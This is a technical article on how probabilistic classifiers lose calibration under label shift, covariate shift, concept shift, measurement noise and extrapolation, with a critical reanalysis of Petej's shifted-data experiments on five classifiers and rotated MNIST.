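Elkan proved the result for two classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derived it for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). Their formula multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Tasche, in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (2025), traces the special case for logistic regression back to at least 1979.

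Saerens and colleagues motivate the correction with case-control studies, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train many medical scores on deliberately balanced classes, although the disease is rarer in the clinic. Suppose 50% of the training cases have the disease but only 10% of the clinic's patients do. The odds of disease fall from 1 to 1/9, so the odds for each prediction should be divided by 9. A prediction of 0.80 has odds of 4, which should become 4/9, or a probability of 0.31.

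| Prediction | Correct probability at 10% prevalence | Error (percentage points) | Prediction ÷ correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 8.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 17 | 7.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 40 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 50 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 49 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 27 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 7 | 1.1 |

When prevalence changes, the error in percentage points is largest for middling predictions, because inputs that produce predictions near 0 or 1 indicate the class almost regardless of prevalence. If the class odds rise or fall by a factor of k, the largest possible error is (√k − 1)/(√k + 1), and it occurs where the prediction and the correct probability are equally far from 50% on opposite sides. When the odds fall by a factor of 9, the largest error is 0.5, at a prediction of 0.75 and a correct probability of 0.25. The relative error in this case is largest for low predictions,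 and a predicted risk of 1% is almost nine times too high.

The ECE itself has a simple formula if the classifier was calibrated on the source data. All its errors now have the same sign, so the ECE is just the gap between the mean prediction and the new event rate. Let D be the mean prediction among positives minus the mean prediction among negatives, which label shift leaves unchanged. Then

ECE = |new event rate − old event rate| × (1 − D)

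The better a classifier discriminates between the classes, the less label shift harms its calibration. A constant prediction has D = 0, so its ECE after the fall from 50% to 10% is 0.40. With D = 0.6 the ECE is 0.16, and with perfect separation of the classes it is 0.

The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction, here log(1/9), or about −2.2, so the calibration slope stays at 1 and the intercept drops to −2.2. The AUC does not change because it depends only on how scores are distributed within each class.

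The main assumption, that inputs within each class keep their distribution, is most plausible when the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms (Podkopaev and Ramdas, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, 2021). Even then it can fail. Vovk's *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) considers a classifier that tells colds, flu and Covid-19 apart by their symptoms. An epidemic changes only how common each disease is, but a new variant may also change the symptoms, which would make the odds correction wrong. (Vovk calls such a change in P(X | Y) concept shift.) The assumption is also doubtful when the inputs cause the label, as when age and blood pressure help determine who will have a heart attack. If heart attacks become more common because the population has aged, the inputs within each class will usually have changed too.

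Elkan stresses that the theorem concerns true probabilities, which a trained classifier only estimates. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that a weaker condition is enough, because the correction also holds for bins of predictions. If the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so does the distribution of any score computed from them, and Bayes' rule also applies to the score. A classifier that was calibrated only in the group sense on the source data will therefore be calibrated on the target data after the correction.

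Correcting for a change in class frequencies leaves a miscalibrated classifier's error in log-odds unchanged, but its error in probability can grow or shrink. Suppose a patient's true risk is 0.80 on the source data and the classifier predicts 0.90. After the correction for a fall in prevalence from 50% to 10%, the true risk is 0.31 and the prediction is 0.50, so the error grows from 10 points to 19. If the true risk was 0.05 and the prediction 0.10, the error shrinks from 5 points to less than one. Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the growth by a multiple of κ, which is calculated by dividing each class's new frequency by its source frequency, then dividing the larger ratio by the smaller. In this example the ratios are 1.8 for healthy patients and 0.2 for ill ones, so κ is 9. Their bound also has a term for error in the new class frequencies, which analysts often have to estimate. For such reasons,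 *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) recommends calibrating overconfident classifiers before using their probabilities in the correction.

### Covariate shift

If the event rate falls because the inputs have changed in frequency, the right correction may be none at all. Tasche describes covariate shift as "rather benign in principle" for this reason. Suppose the classifier equals the true risk, f(x) = r(x), for every input that occurs in the target data. Then, with the averages taken over the target data,

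E[Y | f(X)] = E[r(X) | f(X)] = E[f(X) | f(X)] = f(X)

Under covariate shift, the average outcome among cases with the same inputs X stays at r(X). If a classifier f predicts exactly this average, so that f = r, then the cases that receive a given prediction have an average outcome equal to that prediction. This is true regardless of how often each input occurs, so the classifier stays calibrated however much the mix of inputs changes.

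Few classifiers satisfy f(x) = r(x), and one that is calibrated only on average can fail when the mix of cases changes, as in the earlier example of the 30% predictions. Take a calibrated score of 0.7 that covers two equally large groups, one with a true risk of 0.9 and the other with a true risk of 0.5. If the lower-risk group grows to 90% of the cases with that score, the frequency becomes

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54

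and the prediction is 16 points too high. Other mixtures could put the frequency anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Recalibration on the source data can't prevent this, because a function of the score gives both groups the same new probability.

How much a change in the population can damage calibration depends on how widely true risks vary among cases with the same score. A constant prediction is the extreme case. It gives everyone the same score, so any change in the population that alters the event rate makes it wrong. A logistic regression that omits an important interaction, or a forest of very shallow trees, also gives the same score to cases with different risks. A more flexible classifier can separate these cases if it has enough data.

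Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for the event's frequency at each score to survive covariate shift. They call it the expectation consistency condition. For two classes it reads

E_source[r(X) | f(X) = s] = E_target[r(X) | f(X) = s] for every score s

In words, the average true risk among cases with a given score must be the same in both datasets. In the two-group example it is 0.7 in the source data and 0.54 in the target data, so the condition fails. The proof is short because, under covariate shift, the average of r(X) at a score is the frequency of the event at that score. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of what it guarantees. It is useful because it shows that a classifier stays calibrated even if the mix of cases at a score changes completely, as long as their average risk stays the same.

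Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a single input X that follows a normal distribution with mean −0.5 in the source data and +0.5 in the target data. The classifier's score is 1 − 0.25X² and the true risk is 1 − 0.5|X|. (Both expressions are negative when X is below −2 or above 2, so the example strictly works only if the distributions are cut off at those values.) A score of 0.75 corresponds to X = 1 or X = −1. The source data contain more cases at −1 and the target data more at +1, but the risk is 50% at both points, so the outcome frequency at that score remains 50%.

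The condition preserves errors as well as correct predictions. In the example, the score of 0.75 is 25 points too high both before and after the shift. The ECE can still change, because the target data may contain more cases at the scores where the classifier was already wrong. Suppose a classifier's predictions are well calibrated below 50% and ten points too high above it. If 20% of source cases but 80% of target cases have predictions above 50%, the ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.08, even though the error at each score stays the same.

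An analyst cannot check the condition directly because it involves the true risk of each case. The analyst can estimate that risk from labelled source data, but only for inputs that the source data cover. Afrin and Shihab state that methods that reweight source cases to resemble the target data also require this coverage, and require that P(Y | X) has not changed.

### Concept shift

When P(Y | X) changes, even a classifier that equalled the true risk becomes wrong. How wrong depends on the change, and no general formula exists, but random label flips make a useful simple case. Suppose that a fraction a of labels flips from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, regardless of the inputs. A case with prediction f is then positive either because it was positive and kept its label or because it was negative and its label flipped:

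new probability = (1 − a)f + a(1 − f) = f + a(1 − 2f)

If the classifier was calibrated before, its error is now

a × |2f − 1|

If 10% of labels are flipped, a prediction of 0.50 is still correct, but 0.90 should be 0.82 and 0.99 should be 0.89. No prediction above 0.90 or below 0.10 can still be correct.

The ECE is 2a times the mean distance of the predictions from 50%, so it is largest for the sharpest classifier. Suppose two classifiers were calibrated on balanced classes, a sharp one that always predicted 5% or 95% and a cautious one that always predicted 40% or 60%. After 10% of labels flip, the ECE is 0.09 for the sharp classifier and 0.02 for the cautious one. Under label shift, the cautious classifier would have the larger ECE, because the sharp one separates the classes better.

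Despite its larger ECE, the sharp classifier still has the better Brier score after the flips, 0.129 against 0.244 for the cautious classifier, because its predictions carry far more information about each case. Very extreme predictions can lose this advantage under log loss, however. A prediction of 0.999 would have an expected log loss of 0.697 after the flips, slightly worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every case.

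The formula assumes that labels flip equally often in both directions and independently of the inputs. If doctors instead miss a fraction a of true cases but never diagnose a healthy patient, the new probability is (1 − a)f and the error is af, which is largest for high predictions and close to zero for low ones. Real changes in definitions or treatment usually affect some kinds of case more than others. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore allows the distribution of labels at each input to differ between the source and target data, which covers both random label noise and hidden causes.

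When a cause is hidden, whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the dataset records. Suppose the two groups with true risks of 0.9 and 0.5 differ in a gene variant. If the dataset includes the variant, a change in the size of the groups is covariate shift, and a classifier that used the variant properly would remain calibrated. If the dataset omits the variant, the same change lowers the best possible prediction from the recorded inputs from 0.7 to 0.54. This is concept shift because P(Y | X) has changed, even though the risk within each group has not.

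#### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal it

The distribution of inputs places no restriction on P(Y | X), so two populations can look identical until someone observes the outcomes. For example, randomly flipping labels changes P(Y | X) but not the inputs, so the predictions and average confidence also stay the same. If the classes are balanced, the event rate stays at 50% too. A monitoring system that compares only inputs or predictions would find no difference between the two datasets.

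A change in the inputs doesn't settle what happened either. Consider again the blood marker that is high in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. When 20% of patients are ill, 26% of all patients have a high reading. Suppose a clinic finds that this share has dropped to 14% but has no new diagnoses to go with the readings. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Share of patients ill | Risk after a high reading |
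|---|---|---|
| Label shift: the disease became rarer | 5% | 32% |
| Covariate shift: high readings became rarer | 12% | 69% |

The clinic should cut its predictions by more than half in one case and leave them unchanged in the other. Other corrections could be right under concept shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas write that assessing uncertainty on the target data is "hopeless without any additional information" about the type of shift.

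Knowing the new event rate narrows the possible probabilities for the target data but does not determine them. Tasche shows this with an example modeled on a bank that assigns borrowers to 17 rating grades. In the source data, 1% of borrowers default. For the target data, the bank knows how many borrowers are in each grade and expects 5% to default, but does not know which grades the defaults will come from. Tasche adjusted the default probabilities in eight ways. Seven matched the 5% rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but the AUC they implied ranged from 0.80, meaning the grades rank borrowers as well as before, to 0.95, meaning they rank them almost perfectly.

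The exception was the odds correction for label shift, which gave an average default probability of 6%. Under label shift, the distribution of target inputs must be a mixture of the two classes' source input distributions, weighted by the new event rate. Tasche had deliberately chosen target inputs that did not fit such a mixture. Unlabelled inputs can therefore sometimes rule out label shift, but cannot confirm it. They can't rule out covariate shift, because it permits any distribution of inputs that the source data cover.

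### Distortion by noise and miscalibrated instruments

The effect of measurement noise has an exact solution in a simple setting. Suppose the two classes are equally frequent and have a single input x that follows a normal distribution within each class, with means −m and +m and the same variance s². The true log-odds of the positive class are

2mx / s²

Logistic regression can learn this function exactly, given enough data. Now suppose that the instrument used on the target data adds random noise with mean zero and variance t², unrelated to the class. The recorded value w has the same class means but a variance of s² + t², so the correct log-odds are

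2mw / (s² + t²)

The classifier still divides by s². Its log-odds are too large by a constant factor, and the calibration slope is

s² / (s² + t²)

If the noise has the same variance as the original classes, the slope is 0.5. A prediction of 0.90 has odds of 9, and halving the log-odds reduces the odds to 3, so the correct probability is 0.75. The classifier is overconfident because it gives a noisy measurement the same weight as a clean one.

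With unequal classes, the correct predictions shrink towards the event rate instead of 50%. When only 10% of cases are positive and the noise is as large as before, a prediction of 0.90 should be 0.50, while a prediction of 0.10 is still correct. The slope is again 0.5, but the intercept is −1.1 instead of zero.

Noise does not harm calibration if the training data were equally noisy. The classifier then learns to divide by s² + t², and the noise lowers only its discrimination. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* distinguishes measurement error, which can be the same everywhere, from measurement heterogeneity, a difference in measurement between settings. By the same derivation, switching to a better instrument can also harm calibration. If the training data contained the noise and the target data do not, the slope is 2, and a prediction of 0.75 should be 0.90.

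Testing a model on new patients will not necessarily reveal the effect of a change in how an input is measured. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, consider models whose developers and validators measured an input similarly but whose users measure it differently. Their example is body mass index in a model of the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes. The validation data do not include this difference, so its effect has to be worked out from assumptions about how users will measure the input.

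Suppose the class means are two standard deviations apart and an instrument reads every value half a standard deviation too high. The classifier's log-odds are then all too high by 1, so the intercept becomes −1, while the slope stays at 1 and the AUC at 0.92. Adding noise with variance s² to the same classes would lower the AUC to 0.84. Noise would thus be expected to lower both the slope and the AUC, whereas an error in the intercept alone could come from a biased instrument or from label shift.

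These results apply to other classifiers only to the extent that those classifiers have learned the same log-odds. They also assume normal distributions. With other distributions, noise still tends to make predictions too extreme, but the correct log-odds are generally no longer a fixed fraction of the predicted ones, so a single slope cannot describe the error.

### Inputs outside the training range

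Both covariate shift and distortion can produce inputs unlike any in the source data. The source labels contain no evidence about the risk for these inputs, so the prediction depends on how the classifier extrapolates.

Logistic regression extends its straight line for the log-odds beyond the range of the training data. Suppose a model trained on patients up to the age of 80 has log-odds of 0.1 × age − 8. It predicts a risk of 12% at age 60, 50% at age 80 and 88% at age 100. Far enough outside the training range, its predictions approach 0 or 1, even if few training cases lay near the edge of that range.

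A decision tree places its thresholds between values that occur in the training data. Any age above 80 falls on the same side of every threshold as 80, so patients aged 80 and 100 with otherwise identical inputs get the same prediction. The same is true of random forests and gradient-boosted trees, because they average or add up the outputs of trees, and those outputs don't change above 80. If these models had learned the same risks up to 80, they would predict about 50% for everyone older.

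The source data can't determine which of the two is better calibrated. If the true risk levels off at 50%, the trees are correct and logistic regression's prediction at age 100 is 38 percentage points too high. If the log-odds keep rising linearly, logistic regression is correct and the trees' prediction at that age is 38 points too low.

Support vector machines can behave either way. With a linear boundary, the score keeps growing with distance from the boundary, as in logistic regression. With the popular radial kernel, which compares a new case with nearby training cases, the score approaches a fixed number as the case moves away from all of them. Platt scaling then gives every remote case nearly the same probability.

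Tree-based models limit the damage from gross recording errors because their predictions stay flat beyond the range of the training data. Suppose a hospital enters weight in pounds into a model that expects kilograms, so that a patient of 80 kg appears to weigh 176 kg. If each kilogram adds 0.05 to the log-odds, a logistic regression that should predict a risk of 10% predicts 93% instead. A forest that had learned the same relation from patients of up to 130 kg would treat this patient as weighing 130 kg and predict 58%.

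## An experiment with five classifiers and imposed shifts

The derivations for label flips and label shift rank classifiers by calibration error in roughly opposite orders. The sharpest classifier should have the largest error if labels flip at random, whereas the one that separates the classes least well should have the largest error if the class frequencies change. *Protected Probabilistic Classification Library* (Petej, 2025) provides a way to check this, because it applies both shifts to the same classifiers using synthetic data. The paper introduces a Python package that adjusts probabilities as new labels arrive, but it also gives results for the unadjusted classifiers.

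The datasets had 20 features and two, three, five or ten classes. Petej trained logistic regression, naive Bayes, a random forest, a support vector machine and XGBoost with default settings on 2,000 cases, tested them on 1,000, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

The first 500 test cases followed the same distribution as the training data. Petej altered the other 500 by swapping labels (concept shift), keeping only cases in which one feature was below zero (covariate shift), or removing class 0 (label shift), and then shuffled all the test cases together. The table gives the calibration errors for two classes, with averages over all class counts in the last row.

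| Classifier | No shift | Labels swapped | Feature restricted | Class 0 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.043 | 0.373 | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Support vector machine | 0.050 | 0.366 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Random forest | 0.056 | 0.429 | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| XGBoost | 0.017 | 0.456 | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.108 | 0.462 | 0.110 | 0.105 |
| Average, 2 to 10 classes | 0.057 | 0.199 | 0.088 | 0.074 |

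Before any shift, XGBoost was the best calibrated of the five on two classes, although it did poorly with default settings in the benchmark by Manokhin and Grønhaug. Clean synthetic data may explain the difference. Petej probably generated the data with scikit-learn's *make_classification*, which by default assigns only 1% of labels at random, so boosted trees have few misleading labels to fit. It also adds redundant features that combine the informative ones. Naive Bayes counts such evidence more than once, which is consistent with its poor result.

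### What the printed figures measure

The figures that Petej calls ECE are almost certainly root-mean-square errors. They come from *Uncertainty Calibration Library* (Kumar, 2019), a package published to accompany the paper by Kumar and colleagues. By default, the package applies the debiased estimator described earlier to each class, using 15 bins with equal numbers of cases. It sets negative totals to zero and then takes the square root.

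Thirteen of the 320 printed results for unprotected classifiers, with and without recalibration, are exactly 0.000, which suggests that Petej used this default. An ordinary ECE on 1,000 cases would hardly ever be that small. A root mean square is never smaller than the average absolute gap in the same bins, so apart from the correction for chance, the figures should be somewhat higher than an ordinary ECE.

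The results include more zeros than expected. An average over five seeds can be zero only if every seed gives zero or something very close to it. For a perfectly calibrated two-class model, the corrected total is negative slightly more than half the time, so all five seeds should give zero about once in twenty attempts. But 11 of the 30 recalibrated two-class results with no shift or with the feature restriction are zero. These results share test data, so they are not independent, but luck still seems an unlikely explanation. The zeros would be easier to explain if Petej combined the seeds before the package cut off negative totals.

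Small differences between other entries are also unreliable. With 1,000 cases, a calibrated classifier can easily have a measured error of 0.02 in a single run, so the change in XGBoost's error from 0.017 to 0.023 under the feature restriction is little evidence that its calibration worsened.

### Why swapped labels measure sharpness

Petej discusses the protective method but does not explain why some classifiers had larger errors than others after the swap. The explanation below is derived from the experiment's design and the printed averages, and is not a finding of the paper.

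Take all the two-class cases with the same prediction f, and let q be the frequency of class 1 among them before the swap. By the label-flip formula, swapping half the labels changes this frequency to

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

The result is the same whatever q was, so the classifier does not need to have been calibrated beforehand. The error of each prediction is therefore its distance from 50%, and the root-mean-square calibration error is

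d = √(mean of (f − ½)²)

This is a measure of sharpness. It depends only on the predictions, so it would be the same whether a classifier's probabilities were excellent or random before the swap. A classifier that always predicted either 87% or 13% would have an error of 0.37, about the same as logistic regression and the support vector machine. The errors of XGBoost and naive Bayes matched that of a classifier that always predicted about 96% or 4%.

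The classifiers' order after the swap is therefore not evidence of how well they withstand concept shift in general. No classifier retains any useful information in this test. Every AUC is 0.5, apart from sampling noise, and the correct probability for every case is 50%, so a constant prediction of 50% would have had no calibration error.

XGBoost's error rose the most, by 0.439, largely because it had been the best predictor. The confident predictions that had given it this advantage became its largest errors after the swap. For a calibrated classifier with balanced classes, the Brier score rises from ¼ − d² before the swap to ¼ + d² after it, where d is the root-mean-square distance of the predictions from ½. This is a rise from 0.04 to 0.46 for XGBoost and from 0.11 to 0.39 for logistic regression. These values are approximate because both classifiers had small calibration errors.

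Naive Bayes's predictions were just as sharp but less justified. Its calibration error was already 0.108, and recalibration on source data made its predictions less extreme. The swap gives naive Bayes and XGBoost nearly the same error because the measure does not depend on whether a classifier's confidence is justified.

Swapping half the labels is also far more severe than most real changes. If only 10% of labels flipped, the root-mean-square error of a calibrated classifier would be 0.2 × d, which is 0.075 for a classifier as sharp as logistic regression and 0.091 for one as sharp as XGBoost. The sharper classifier would still have the larger error, but the difference would be less than 2 percentage points instead of 8, and XGBoost would probably still have the better Brier score.

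### Removing a class mostly reverses the order

With two classes, removing class 0 from the altered cases leaves a test set of about 250 cases of class 0 and 500 of class 1. The frequency of class 1 rises from one half to two thirds. For a classifier that was calibrated before the shift, the label-shift formula gives

ECE = (2/3 − 1/2) × (1 − D)

where D is the difference between the mean predictions for the two classes. Petej does not report D, but the label-swap results make it possible to estimate it. If a classifier is calibrated and the classes are balanced, then D = 4d², because its predictions can be sharp only to the extent that they separate the classes. The swap result for each classifier therefore predicts its error after the removal of class 0.

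| Classifier | d, from the label swap | Predicted ECE | Printed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.373 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Support vector machine | 0.366 | 0.077 | 0.090 |
| Random forest | 0.429 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| XGBoost | 0.456 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.462 | 0.024 | 0.105 |

The prediction works well for logistic regression, the support vector machine and XGBoost. The reported errors are slightly higher than the predicted ones, as expected from a root mean square. XGBoost's sharpness explains why its error was much larger than logistic regression's after the label swap but much smaller after class 0 was removed.

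(The calculation assumes that Petej did not replace the removed cases. If extra cases of class 1 had taken their place, class 1 would make up three quarters of the test set and the predicted ECE for logistic regression would be 0.111. The printed error is lower than that, although a root mean square should be higher.)

The formula does not fit naive Bayes because naive Bayes was miscalibrated even before the shift. Its predictions are sharper than its ability to separate the classes justifies, so the formula predicts too small an error. Its reported error barely changed, from 0.108 to 0.105, but this is not evidence of robustness, because naive Bayes was still the worst calibrated of the five classifiers after the shift.

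#### The forest's improvement

The random forest's measured calibration error fell from 0.056 to 0.019 under the shift, possibly because the forest had been underconfident and the shift cancelled that error. The label-swap results suggest it was underconfident, because recalibration on source data made its predictions sharper, raising d from 0.429 to between 0.443 and 0.456.

But cancellation should work for only some predictions. Suppose the forest predicts 20% for cases with a true probability of 11%, and 80% for cases with a true probability of 89%. Removing half of the class 0 cases doubles the odds of class 1. The first true probability rises from 11% to 20%, which matches the forest's prediction. The second rises from 89% to 94%, so the forest's error grows from 9 percentage points to 14. High predictions also become more common after the shift because a larger share of the cases belongs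 to class 1.

The improvement is larger than underconfidence can explain. The root-mean-square calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between the mean prediction and the event rate. Under label shift, if the forest's mean prediction was correct beforehand, that gap is (1/6) × (1 − D). For a classifier with sharpness d and initial calibration error e, D is at most 4d(d + e). The forest has d = 0.429 and e = 0.056, so D is at most 0.83 and the calibration error after the shift should be at least 0.028.

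The printed error is 0.019. With five seeds, this could be partly due to chance, and the forest's mean prediction may also have been slightly too high before the shift. Neither possibility is a reason to expect a forest's calibration to improve the next time a class becomes rarer.

The forest fit the theory better after recalibration. Platt scaling reduced its error on unshifted data to 0.000 and raised d to 0.446. The formula then gives an ECE of 0.034 after the removal of class 0, which matches the printed error. With isotonic regression, however, the printed error after the removal is 0.000. By the same bound, the true error should be at least 0.018, so the zero is almost certainly an artefact of the measure. When predictions contain many repeated values, as those from isotonic regression usually do, Kumar's package gives each distinct value its own bin and counts the error of any bin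 with a single case as zero.

### How the design dilutes the shifts

Half of the original test cases are unaltered, so the printed errors are measured on a mixture of old and new data. For a classifier calibrated before the label swap, the error in the altered half alone is |2f − 1|, twice the error in the mixture. It would be about 0.75 for a classifier as sharp as logistic regression and 0.91 for one as sharp as XGBoost. A user who applied the classifier only to the new population would get these larger errors.

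Mixing the swapped half with the unchanged half makes the errors smaller but harder to repair. In the swapped half alone, the classifier ranks cases as informatively as before, but in reverse, so an AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.10. Replacing each prediction f with 1 − f would correct this. Once Petej shuffles the two halves together, unchanged and reversed cases share the same predictions, so no function of the prediction can do better than 50%.

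The dilution is even stronger when Petej removes class 0. The altered part of the two-class test set then contains only class 1, so the predicted probability of class 1 should be 100% for every case in it. A calibrated classifier as sharp as logistic regression would give those cases a mean prediction of about 78%, an error of 22 percentage points. Those cases make up only a third of the remaining test set, so the average error across the whole set is 7 points.

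#### More classes, smaller effects

With more than two classes, the effect of the swap depends on which labels Petej exchanged. If the swap involved only two of ten classes, it would change the labels of only a fifth of the cases in the altered half of the test set, or a tenth of the whole set. The per-class measure would dilute the effect further because it also averages over the eight classes whose labels didn't change.

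The table compares the printed averages with the error of an ideal classifier that always gave the correct class 100% probability before such a swap.

| Classes | Ideal classifier after the swap | Average of the five, no shift | Average of the five after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.051 | 0.215 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.066 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.054 | 0.061 |

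The averages fall much as the ideal classifier's error does, so a swap of two classes plausibly explains the results. With ten classes, the average error rises by only 0.007, and the forest's error falls from 0.078 to 0.066. Classifiers with more classes had fewer changed labels, and the measure spread the resulting errors over more classes, so these results don't show that such classifiers resist concept shift better.

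The overall average of 0.199 therefore depends heavily on the class counts used. It would have been 0.417 if the experiment had used two classes throughout, and 0.061 if it had used ten.

### The feature restriction and its three-class jump

Keeping only cases where a particular feature was below zero had almost no effect with two, five or ten classes. Across those 15 results, the average error was 0.058 without the shift and 0.057 with it. This covariate shift should be harmless if the classifiers learned the right risks. They had access to the feature, and the training data presumably contained many cases on both sides of zero, so the classifiers did not have to extrapolate.

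The chosen feature may also have been irrelevant to the classes. The usage example for Petej's package, on the PyPI page *Protected classification*, generates data with 10 informative features. With the generator's other defaults, two more features are combinations of those ten and the remaining eight are pure noise. If the experiment used similar data and restricted one of the noise features, it in effect drew a random subset of cases, which would not change the population in any way that mattered.

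The three-class results look completely different.

| Classifier, three classes | No shift | Feature restricted | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.034 | 0.130 | 0.176 |
| Logistic regression | 0.027 | 0.167 | 0.210 |
| Random forest | 0.055 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| XGBoost | 0.023 | 0.208 | 0.232 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.258 |

These five results account for the whole rise in the average error under the feature restriction, from 0.057 to 0.088. Covariate shift is unlikely to explain them. If half of the original cases had the feature below zero, the share in the mixed test set would rise to between two thirds and three quarters, depending on whether Petej replaced the discarded cases. XGBoost's predictions were almost calibrated before the restriction, so any errors on one side of zero must have cancelled those on the other. For such a modest change to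 produce an error of 0.208, the predictions would have to be off by about 40 to 60 percentage points on each side, in opposite directions. A boosted model can split on the feature and would have learned to correct an error that large.

One bad seed cannot explain the jump either. If XGBoost's error had stayed at 0.023 for four of the seeds, the fifth would have needed an error of 0.95 to bring the average to 0.208, but this measure cannot exceed 0.82 with three classes.

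The errors resemble those from the three-class label swap but are somewhat smaller, and the classifiers rank in the same order except that logistic regression and the random forest change places. Some altered or misaligned labels in the three-class data would produce a pattern like this, but nothing in the paper confirms this, and Petej does not comment on the jump. Without an explanation for it, the average of 0.088 is poor evidence that covariate shift harms calibration. The results for the other class counts suggest that this restriction did no measurable harm.

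### Recalibrating on source data

Petej also recalibrated each classifier with isotonic regression, Platt scaling and Venn-ABERS prediction, using two-fold cross-validation. Petej trained each copy of a classifier on half of the available data and fitted the recalibration function to the other half. The following averages cover all classifiers and class counts.

| Test data | Original | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Venn-ABERS |
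|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.057 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| Labels swapped | 0.199 | 0.187 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Feature restricted | 0.088 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 0.060 |
| Class 0 removed | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.061 |

The original support vector machine had probably already gone through Platt scaling, because its results are identical to those in the Platt scaling column for all 16 combinations of shift and class count. The comparison therefore does not show how much Platt scaling improves the raw scores of a support vector machine.

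Without a shift, Venn-ABERS prediction more than halved the average error. After the label swap, it reduced the error by only 6%, and Platt scaling, the best of the three methods in that test, reduced it by 9%. A recalibration function fitted to source data reflects how often each prediction was right before the labels changed, so it contains no information about the swap.

Even the small average improvement came almost entirely from naive Bayes. Without naive Bayes, the average error after the swap is 0.187 for the original classifiers, 0.188 with isotonic regression, 0.181 with Platt scaling and 0.190 with Venn-ABERS prediction. For naive Bayes with two classes, the three methods cut the error from 0.462 to about 0.39 by making its predictions less extreme, which always counts as an improvement in this test.

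The same mechanism also affected the forest. Recalibration corrected its underconfidence on the source data by making its predictions sharper, but this raised its two-class error after the swap from 0.429 to as much as 0.456.

Recalibration still helped under the feature restriction, except in the three-class results, which are unexplained. Across the other class counts, Venn-ABERS prediction had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.029 without a shift. One would expect this if the restriction left the relation between predictions and outcomes largely unchanged.

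After class 0 was removed, the average gains from recalibration were small, and Platt scaling slightly increased the average error. Recalibrating on source data can remove an error that existed before the shift, but it cannot correct for the change in class odds. For logistic regression with two classes, the error was 0.088 without recalibration and 0.092 with Platt scaling, because the source data did not reflect the increased odds of class 1.

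## Experiments that distort the inputs

A distortion changes the recorded inputs while the labels stay correct, whereas swapping labels or removing a class leaves each input as it was. Petej tested the effect of rotation on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Petej trained a small convolutional network, a kind of neural network that learns local patterns in images, on upright digits, then rotated half of the 10,000 test images by between 10 and 90 degrees. The results were averaged over five runs. Because the classifier was a convolutional network, they do not directly describe the standard tabular classifiers.

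| Rotation | Calibration error | After temperature scaling | Brier score | Log loss | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 30° | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 50° | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 90° | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.45 | 1.52 | 1.82 |

Every measure got worse as the angle grew. Petej gives no result for an entirely upright test set, so the effect of the first 10 degrees is unknown.

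A calibration error of 0.081 with half the digits turned on their sides is more serious than it looks. As in the tabular experiments, the figure is probably a root mean square over all classes, and it stays low because most of the ten probabilities for any image are close to zero and nearly correct. A network that was certain of every answer, right about all the upright digits and wrong about all the rotated ones, would score only about 0.17 on this measure, compared with a top-label ECE of 0.50.

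The log loss is easier to interpret. Assuming the network did no worse on upright images than on the 10-degree test set, its log loss on the images rotated by 90 degrees was about 3. That is worse than the 2.3 it would have scored by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, regardless of the image.

Temperature scaling increased the log loss by 13% at 10 degrees and by about 20% at the larger angles. Petej does not say which images determined the temperature, but only test images were rotated, so they were presumably upright. The temperature was almost certainly below 1, because a higher one would have reduced the log loss on the badly rotated digits. In other words, the network had been underconfident on upright images, and the correction made all its predictions more extreme. Recalibration harmed the random forest in the same way in the label-swap experiment. (Petej's own method,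 which keeps adjusting as labels arrive, reduced the errors.)

Some of this probably applies to the standard classifiers too. With any classifier, undistorted calibration data contain no information about the distortion, and confidence may fall more slowly than accuracy. The size of the error may not carry over, because it depends on how a classifier handles unfamiliar inputs. Rotation also moves every pen stroke to different pixels at once, and few changes to a table of patient records are that drastic.

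### Measuring one input differently

The most direct evidence on tabular data comes from medicine. *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models* (Luijken, Wynants and colleagues, 2020) examines nine cases in which doctors might measure an input differently from the researchers who developed a model. All the models were logistic regressions. The data came from 5,914 women with ovarian masses, 19,866 colorectal cancer patients tested for inherited mutations, and 75 women in early pregnancy.

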